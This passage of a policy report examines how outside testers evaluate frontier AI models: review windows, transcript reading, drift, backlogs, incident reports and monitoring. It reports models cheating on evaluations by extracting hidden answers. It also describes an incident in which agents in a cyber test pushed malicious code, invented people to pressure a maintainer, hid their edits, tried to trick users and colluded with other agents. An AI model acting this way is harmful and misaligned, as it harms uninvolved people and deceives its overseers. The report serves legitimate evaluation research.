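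|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | AISI | 3 working days | Not specified | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | CAISI | One-week window | Not specified | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Apollo Research | Less than 12 days | Two checkpoints, received two days apart | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
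| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR | Not specified | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | METR | 10 working days | The model, with test scores and answers from Anthropic | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | AISI | None | None | Ticong |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at some point in its training. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results apply to the model that OpenAI released, though the product adds safeguards. SecureBio tested two versions that may have differed from the one customers got.

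Three working days is very little for tests as demanding as AISI's. Apollo's case is more telling. It decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Someone who read only that Apollo had early access might have assumed it found nothing wrong.

Some testers have had longer. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, and spent three weeks on the evaluation. OpenAI gave red-teamers snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch, although they were giving feedback on a model that was still changing, not measuring a finished one. These cases can't show whether testing windows are getting shorter, because developers often don't disclose how long testers had and may be more likely to do so when it reflects well on them.

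### Where the days go

Running the tests often takes less time than the rest of the evaluation. METR's standard measurement needs about a day of running time but takes one to two weeks overall. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, reports that the institute could complete a set of automated tests within a few days, but needed one to two weeks when it included quality checks and a report.

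Before they can start, testers need accounts with high enough usage limits and tools that work with the new model. Developers can save them days by preparing in advance, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside assessors.

Adapting tasks and eliciting a model's abilities depend mostly on skilled people. Testers can debug their tasks on older models beforehand, and AISI periodically runs its tests on public models to get comparison scores. But a new model may need different instructions or tools, and it may do something that calls for a new experiment, as Apollo found. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tools for the specific model or repeat failed tests.

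Software can reduce the number of runs. Testers normally decide in advance how often to repeat each task, so they keep repeating tasks on which the model's success rate is already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a program that tracks the uncertainty range around each estimated success rate and ends the runs when the range is narrow enough or no longer changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data, because a single rare success may be what the testers are looking for.

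These savings will be smaller where they matter most. If testers attempt a simulated network attack only ten times, they can cut few attempts, and if they run all the attempts at once, cutting some will save money but few days. Each run is also getting longer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that a tighter limit on computing can lower the score, so testers can't safely cut runs short to meet a deadline.

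Reading transcripts takes longer still. For AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts and found problems including refusals and faulty tools. Many of the transcripts run to dozens of pages. Even at an average of ten pages, one person reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 133 working days to read them all. When CAISI looked for cheating, it found reading every transcript by hand infeasible and used language models to help.

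Testers can't skip this work, because cheating is common. AISI reported on its blog in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. METR found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval: 13 to 11,400) if it left them out. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, although it had the final checkpoint and the raw chain of thought. More runs of the same tasks would hardly have helped, since the difficulty was how to count the cheating attempts.

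Finally, the developer may have to check the report for secrets. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Automation does little to shorten this review or the time a developer needs to act on a finding. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before release.

### Transect and the reading problem

In October, AISI released Transect, a free tool that is its newest answer to the reading problem (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). A tester first describes a family of tests, such as simulated network attacks, and defines the kinds of behaviour to look for. Transect then arranges everything the agent did on a timeline. Ordinary programs extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens the agent used or when a human sent it a message, and language models label what the agent was doing at each stage. Every label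 links to the passage it is based on, so a reviewer can go straight to a suspicious episode and check it.

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a single attempt at a machine-learning research project by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent set up 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the 13 million tokens (nearly ten million words) generated during the attempt. The timeline showed that the agents spent most of their effort on practical work and writing the paper, with little sign of a sustained period of developing hypotheses. A reviewer would struggle to learn this from a score for the finished paper.

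Several language models may agree on a label and all be wrong, and the choice of models and categories can change what a reviewer concludes. Transect records these choices so that others can check them, but Pilditch and colleagues leave the final judgment to the human reviewer. The demonstration shows that Transect can direct a reviewer's attention within a very long record. One worked example can't establish how many days it would save AISI in a real review window.

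### What can a tester claim after three days, two weeks or a month?

After three days, a tester can responsibly report scores on existing automated tests, compare them with earlier models' scores, and describe any obvious way around the safeguards. A success is evidence even after so short a test, but a low score supports only a statement such as "we found no sign of a large jump on these tasks". AISI itself warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

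In 2024, AISI allowed roughly two weeks for its standard tier of testing, in which staff adjust the tools for the model, examine individual successes and failures, and do some expert red-teaming. Testers can then compare the new model with earlier ones more confidently and say which failures came from the test and which from the model. A negative finding is more informative if the testers list what they tried, though the score is still only a lower bound on what the model can do.

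With a month, testers can build tasks for the specific model, repeat failed tests and bring in specialists to attack the safeguards. AISI's most intensive tier took several weeks and could include uplift studies with human participants. If testers still can't get past the safeguards after that long, it is better evidence that less skilled attackers would fail too, especially if the testers had fine-tuning or white-box access. A month of prompting alone narrows the gap in the evidence that a week of it leaves, but doesn't close it.

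AISI drew up these tiers when models were much weaker. Automated tests may now be faster to run and check, but agents work for longer and produce far more output to review, so the estimates are probably too short for the most capable agents.

A developer's conclusions should be just as modest. Anthropic wrote that METR's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 "produced findings consistent with" Anthropic's own assessment that the risk from automated AI research was low. That wording fairly describes a limited outside test, provided readers don't take it to mean that METR confirmed the model was safe.

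### Should developers give testers longer?

With more time, testers should miss fewer dangers because they can try more ways to bring out a model's abilities. They should also raise fewer false alarms because they can rerun a test that gives a surprising result and check it for faults. This directly benefits developers, since a false alarm could delay a release for no reason. Governments and customers also have more reason to trust a thorough check.

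The main objection to giving testers 20 business days is delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, and 20 business days would have taken up nearly 40% of that time. The delay is smaller if outsiders work alongside the developer's own testers, but the model may change during testing, so they could spend weeks on a version that the developer never releases.

Leaks are another concern. A tester who has studied the filters knows how to get past them, and a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and architecture. Someone who tests for several companies may also carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that contracts and technical controls can reduce the risk, but they accept that those controls take up staff time at the developer, which may have few people who know how to set them up.

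They suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh these drawbacks, partly because companies often undergo outside assessments that no law requires. This inference is weak because a company that volunteers a week of black-box access may not find a month of white-box access worthwhile.

The case for longer windows is strongest when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. AISI's tiers reflect this, with quick tests for every model and longer ones only when the quick tests produce something worrying or surprising. But this works only if the developer agrees in advance to extend the window, because once it has announced a launch date, it has a strong incentive to put off investigating a surprising result. The American order of June 2026 does not help testers get more time, because it sets 30 days as a maximum.

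### Making better use of the window

Standard agreements would let testers start work on the first day instead of negotiating. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum conditions for access, and its drafters concluded that substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days. A standard contract could also set the terms of the developer's review. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also saw a benefit in experimenting without the friction of a formal oversight relationship, so a contract that came too early might discourage developers from offering new kinds of access.

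Secure remote access could let testers examine a model's internals without receiving its parameters. The model stays on the developer's servers, and testers request particular measurements through an interface. Their accounts expire automatically, and a log records what they did. Sensitive documents can stay in a company reading room, an arrangement inspectors in other industries already use. More ambitious methods still have practical problems. Secure enclaves, which let two parties compute together while hiding their data from each other, require everyone to be online at once, and cryptographic proofs remain inefficient for very large computations. Testers also have secrets to protect. Under the Code, developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the testers' permission, which helps keep test questions out of future training data.

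Testing earlier versions is probably the easiest way to gain time. Testers could adapt their tasks and tools to a checkpoint from the middle of training, then use the last few days before release to repeat the most important tests on the final version. Repeating them is essential because late training can change what a model can do and how readily it refuses. Signatories to the Code already commit to running lighter tests themselves at chosen points in a model's development.

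Some questions can't be answered by a review before release, however long it lasts. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI could detect such problems. It worried more about a later model that appeared better behaved because training had taught it to evade the developer's monitoring. METR wrote that checking for this requires deep access to internal systems, which traditional testing before release does not provide. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems and have typically tested checkpoints through an interface. Assessors working inside a developer could follow a model through training and see how the developer's staff use it, but they would need much closer and longer cooperation than any tester in the table received.

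## Can testing keep up with systems already in use?

Outside testers have enough people to examine the most important releases from the leading companies, but they can't examine every change made to a chatbot or agent after release. They also see almost nothing of how people use these systems. Some of these gaps would be easy to close, but closing others would require someone to read private conversations.

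### Three meanings of "real time"

People who call for real-time testing may want testers to check every version before release, retest the live service on a schedule, or watch actual use as it happens.

To check every version before release, testers need the exact product, including its instructions, tools and filters, and notice of each change. AISI and CAISI get this kind of access only for selected models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes one such case. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess its capabilities, then launched it publicly on 9 July. The arrangement covered that launch but not later updates.

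Retesting a live service takes only an account and a budget, so universities and nonprofits can do it too. Testers are better off using ordinary accounts, because a developer that recognises them could give them a better version of the service.

Watching actual use is the only one of the three approaches that can reveal a harm nobody thought to test for, but it requires records of what people ask and how the system responds. Developers hold these records for the services they run. Outsiders have to rely on what developers choose to share or what a court or regulator can demand.

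### How a product drifts from the tested version

In the best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to guessing. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

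Many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that the June version had merely begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which prevented the code from running unedited. The first draft of the study had also tested only prime numbers, on which the model's accuracy appeared to fall from 98% to 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. But a business whose software expected code without formatting marks would still have had a broken product in June, and it could not have foreseen this from the March test results.

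A developer can also make a product worse without noticing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

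A deployed system's behavior can change even when its model doesn't. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages after the company altered the code that supplied its instructions. According to xAI, the change was live for 16 hours and had nothing to do with the underlying language model. White-box access to that model would not have helped a tester foresee the posts.

Small changes to a model can matter a great deal once it has tools. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, calls Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 incremental improvements, yet with these models Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily work. This is a problem for any scheme that tests minor updates less thoroughly, because nobody may know whether an update is minor until people have used it.

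Users also change systems after deployment. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though by less, so a company could weaken its own product's safeguards by accident. Customers also connect agents to outside tools. AISI has analysed 177,000 such tools to learn what tasks agents perform. A test bed can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations.

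A product can become less safe even if nobody changes it, because attackers learn. AISI's testers have found "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in every frontier model they tested, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for producing such attacks against the best-defended systems, so a filter that blocked attacks in January could have failed in March.

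### How large is the backlog?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a test bed has three teams and that each needs three weeks for an evaluation. Together they finish one a week. If developers release 1.25 models a week, the backlog grows by a quarter of a model each week, or 13 a year. With *k* teams, *S* weeks per evaluation and *r* releases a week, the yearly growth is

52 × (*r* − *k*/*S*).

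The problem looks milder with real release counts from 2026. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese tally of flagship models, lists eight from Anthropic, six from OpenAI and at least 28 from ten Chinese developers between the start of the year and 22 September. That is at least 42 models in 265 days, or about 1.1 a week. At that rate, the three imaginary teams would fall behind by about six models a year, and a fourth team would remove the backlog. Two teams would be enough to test the models from Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

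These figures understate the testers' workload, because the tally leaves out Google, Meta and xAI as well as every change to a filter, a tool or a set of instructions. They are also based on evenly spaced releases, but releases often cluster. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), which cites a CNBC report, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models within three days in the first week of September. With three teams, the fourth model would have waited three weeks for a free team, and its results would have arrived after six weeks.

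The records of AISI and CAISI give some idea of actual testing capacity. AISI had evaluated more than 30 systems since late 2023, according to BABL AI's account of a trends report that covers models released up to October 2025. That is about one every three and a half weeks, or roughly a quarter of the rate at which flagships appeared in 2026. CAISI's roughly 40 evaluations come to about one every two weeks, if they began with its first agreements in August 2024. Both may work faster now, and neither tries to test everything. AISI said in 2024 that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. In practice, testers skip some models instead of building up a backlog, and nobody publishes a list of the skipped models.

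A test bed can also stop working for a while. The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident it reported in August, and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six models between them.

### How long is a result current?

A backlog is a matter of staffing. Whether a result is still current when it arrives is a separate problem, and hiring more teams does not solve it. If a version stays in use for *L* days and testers need *S* days from its release, a current result exists for only

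1 − *S*/*L*

of the version's life, or for none of it if *S* is longer than *L*. With a 21-day evaluation and a 42-day version, that is half. If the testers start *W* days before release, *S* − *W* takes the place of *S*, provided the developer doesn't change the model in the meantime.

The table applies this to some real intervals. The first column of results assumes that testers start on the day of release and take 21 days, the next assumes they start 14 days earlier, and the last assumes an automated test that takes three days.

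| Life of a version | 21-day test | With a 14-day head start | Three-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days (illustration) | 50% | 83% | 93% |
| 46 days (Anthropic's average gap between models, first half of 2026) | 54% | 85% | 93% |
| 26 days (the same, second half of 2026) | 19% | 73% | 88% |
| 57 to 60 days (the gaps between Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5) | 63–65% | 88% | 95% |
| 3 days (the GPT-4o update of April 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

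The 26-day row is probably too pessimistic, because a new Fable model doesn't replace an Opus model and customers often stay with an old version for a while, though not for long. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, that put the half-life of an AI model at six weeks. If this means a model's traffic halves every six weeks from launch, about 71% of its use comes after day 21. A three-week test of such a model would still be useful, even though it would finish after launch.

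A two-week head start improves coverage far more than any plausible increase in staff would, so the review window matters even to people who care only about the finished product. The usual kind of evaluation will never be in time for changes that last three days or 16 hours.

### A target that speeds up

Results also go stale because each new model can do more than the last. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, task length grows by only about 11% during a three-week evaluation, but by about 46% during an eleven-week one, which is enough to matter. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend.

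The evidence of acceleration extends beyond hacking. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past scores on four measures of ability, checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks most closely at what is causing AI development to accelerate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and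 October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The public evidence is only suggestive. But if the central estimate is right, a three-week evaluation now spans as much progress as a six-week one did in early 2025.

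Public testing alone might have missed the acceleration that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looks only at released models can still interpret the trend as one jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this interpretation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR's own reviews show that even a well-informed outsider can fall months behind deployed systems. On 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about an August report that covered models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding came almost four months after 15 July, too late to serve as an early warning, and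 Anthropic had released several newer models by then. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Risks that arise before release

On 12 October 2026, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". This is a problem for any test bed built around release dates. AISI wants to work with developers on best practice that could later become formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements.

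Developers use their best models internally long before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A three-week review before the announcement would have started after staff had already been using the model for at least three weeks. Safeguards may not be in place at that stage. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

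OpenAI has gone further than AISI in one respect. It wrote in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it admitted that this documentation could not yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal at least puts the check at the right time, but an outsider would still have to read the documents and be able to test the claims in them.

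### Automated retesting

The cheapest improvement would be a standard set of tests that runs on live products every week. Suppose a system passes 90% of its tasks and a tester wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 85%, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed in each round is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. This comes to about 680 runs. At the $2 or so a run that Princeton's team paid for testing agents, a weekly check would cost around $70,000 a year for each product, which is tiny beside AISI's budget. The tester should expect two or three false alarms a year and would need to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

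Much of the software already exists. The AI Security Institute has published a playbook that other organisations can use to build their own evaluation platform, with open-source code for some of its parts.

A weekly check of this kind would have caught the change in GPT-4's code formatting, and it might have caught the flattery if anyone had written a test for it. It would not catch rare failures, because by the rule of three a tester needs 300,000 clean runs to rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 tasks. Reusing the same questions also exposes them to the developer every week. Automatic scores are also becoming less informative for the most capable models, whose abilities are improving and "getting harder to measure", as Kinniment and colleagues put it in the title of their November update. A weekly test is therefore best used to detect sudden changes in the scores, which people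 with more time could then investigate.

### Field tests

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in May 2024, addresses the risk that laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. It examines each application at three levels. Testers check whether it does what its makers say, red-teamers try to make it misbehave, and in field tests, recruited members of the public use it much as they would at home.

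The pilot used harmless tasks. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for systems that must withhold some information. The others planned meals and gave travel advice. People who are not trying to break a system phrase things in ways no tester would think of, and they may misread or over-trust the answers. Testing the software alone can't reveal these behaviors.

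Field testing is slow, however, because researchers have to recruit people, observe them and interpret the results, and the findings apply to the version those people used. Paid volunteers also differ from customers, since a person asking a chatbot about a television plot has nothing at stake, unlike someone asking about a lump on their body. ARIA's method therefore suits questions whose answers are likely to hold across model versions, such as whether people follow medical advice from a chatbot that has warned them not to. It is of little use to a regulator who wants to assess an update released a few days ago.

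### Evaluators inside the company

The government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could see changes as they happen. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come closest to a trial of this arrangement, and staffing doesn't look like an obstacle. At METR's rate, evaluating five leading developers would take 12 or 13 people in total. They would answer one question about each company, so a full programme would need several times as many people.

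Besides the risk of leaks, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a trade-off for internal auditors: frequent audits stay relevant but create friction for the people building the models. The same trade-off applies to outside auditors. Companies can more easily trust internal auditors with secrets, but the public is less likely to trust auditors who work for the company.

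Redaction is the obvious weakness. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. This is much better than silence, but readers still have to take the argument on trust. Government evaluators could at least pass the full version to officials with the power to act on it. These evaluators might also grow sympathetic to the staff they work alongside, as inspectors in other industries have done, and rotating them regularly would be a simple precaution.

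### Incident reports

Incident reports reflect how a deployed system behaves, even if it has changed since its last test. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence about risks while letting companies design their own precautions, and that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also says California needs to ensure that the reports contain enough information and that somebody has the capacity to assess companies' claims.

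The definition is narrow, mostly covering deaths, injuries, stolen model parameters and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Neither Grok's 16-hour incident nor the flattering version of GPT-4o would clearly have met it, though each reached a very large number of people.

Incident reports also don't show how often a system is used, so a regulator can't tell whether ten incidents occurred in a million tasks or a billion. Worse, a company that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than one that doesn't. American aviation has a partial remedy. Pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. An AI regulator could similarly be more lenient with developers that find and report their own problems, and reserve its fines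 for those that hide them.

A report is most useful when an outsider can find out what happened. After OpenAI's agents were involved in hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, METR published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR has to ask for access, while aircraft investigators, who do this kind of work routinely, have a legal right to the wreckage.

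### Watching live use

Developers already monitor use of their services, mostly with software that flags suspicious activity for a person to review. Outsiders could test how well this monitoring works by planting harmful behaviour among ordinary activity and counting how much of it is caught, without seeing any customer's conversations.

A few such checks have taken place. METR has red-teamed the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own internal agents, and in July AISI published early lessons from similar work with frontier companies. METR also wants to learn how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Because these exercises cover agents working inside the companies, they are weak evidence of how well monitoring works across millions of outside users, many of whom do odd things for innocent reasons.

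The methods are also immature. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

When serious harm is rare, monitoring at this scale can produce mostly false alarms, a problem familiar from medical screening. A hypothetical service might handle a million tasks a day, ten of them seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful tasks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, nine of them real. Reviewers would have to look at about a thousand conversations from innocent people to find those nine.

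The main privacy objection is that a live feed of chatbot conversations would make a government test bed a surveillance system, whatever its founders intended. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and companies give them source code and contracts. If a test bed received all this, people with a good reason for discretion might stop asking chatbots for help. Even records that only the developer keeps can be disclosed. In November 2025, in a copyright suit brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute.

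Developers can reduce the intrusion with methods such as Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. They can learn, for example, that many people are asking for help with a new kind of fraud, without reading what anyone wrote. The method is good at finding patterns but bad at finding a rare user who is planning serious harm, because the minimum group size that protects ordinary people's privacy also hides that user.

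Under a reasonable arrangement, the developer would keep the conversations, and outsiders would get the totals, the alarm rates and the right to test the monitor with planted cases. The developer could still falsify the totals, but that risk seems more tolerable than a government archive of everybody's chats, particularly if false figures carried a heavy penalty.

### Open-weight models and the warning they give

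None of this monitoring works for a model that people run on their own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that private hosting returns no data to the provider. In one way such models are easier to test, because the provider can't change them after release and a result for the original file never goes out of date. But nobody else can examine the versions that users modify.

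Testers can instead give advance warning. If open models reliably trail closed ones, a test of today's best closed model shows what anyone will be able to download some months later. To measure the gap, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It had earlier cited outside data showing a gap of four to eight months in general ability.

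The estimate could be too high or too low. AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. It regards the comparison on simulated networks as the weaker evidence because it had few networks to use. The results cover only hacking and can't be carried over to biology. Price matters as well as ability. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. The DeepSeek model sometimes refused a task, and AISI got round this by asking again.

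Four months is long enough to patch known flaws and change passwords, but far too short to replace a water plant's old control systems. Defenders could gain at least six more weeks if testers examined a model like Mythos Preview when its developer first used it internally. Defenders lose time whenever a test result is kept secret or held up in a queue.

Defenders may already have run out of time to prepare for open models that match the big jump of April 2026. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but if the usual lag held, they reached that level between August and November. When AISI tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its developer was due to release the parameters, the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Organisations that have put off repairs since the spring would be safer assuming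 that attackers can now download models this capable.

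## Can dangerous capabilities be tested without causing harm?

To find out whether a model can break into computer networks, testers have to let it try. They want to know what an attacker could do with it, so they give it an attacker's tools, sometimes including access to the open internet, and switch off the filters that would normally stop it. A model set up this way can also attack people who have nothing to do with the test. AISI warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* in August 2025 that models become harder to evaluate safely as they become more capable. A year later, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations.

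### AISI's July incident

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one by testing seven models on them in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

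In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to trick real people and their AI tools into running harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

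The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

The agents' activity began on 25 July and continued for three days before AISI noticed it. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

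Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These figures aren't reliable estimates of the models' usual rates. The runs weren't independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the misbehavior came from one sustained effort by one agent.

### AISI's explanation

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents kept looking for a way to solve the task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it didn't think models with safety training needed that instruction.

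AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools, although it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It also had no system built to monitor the test in real time.

AISI saw a small number of events under unusual conditions. It could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were acting on real people. It also stressed that nobody could buy the models in the configurations it had tested. However, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. This makes AISI's last point less reassuring, because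 those customers' set-up is much closer to AISI's than an ordinary user's is.

### What the October analysis found

On 23 October AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had behaved this way. During long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model carry on, while another program imitated the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

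After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when left to carry on, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. This result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between what they answered and what they did.

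So testers can't rely on what a model says it would do, or on the reasons it gives. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because of evidence that didn't show this, such as a file written for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found was for the maintainer being simulated, the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and found it in other models too, though less often.

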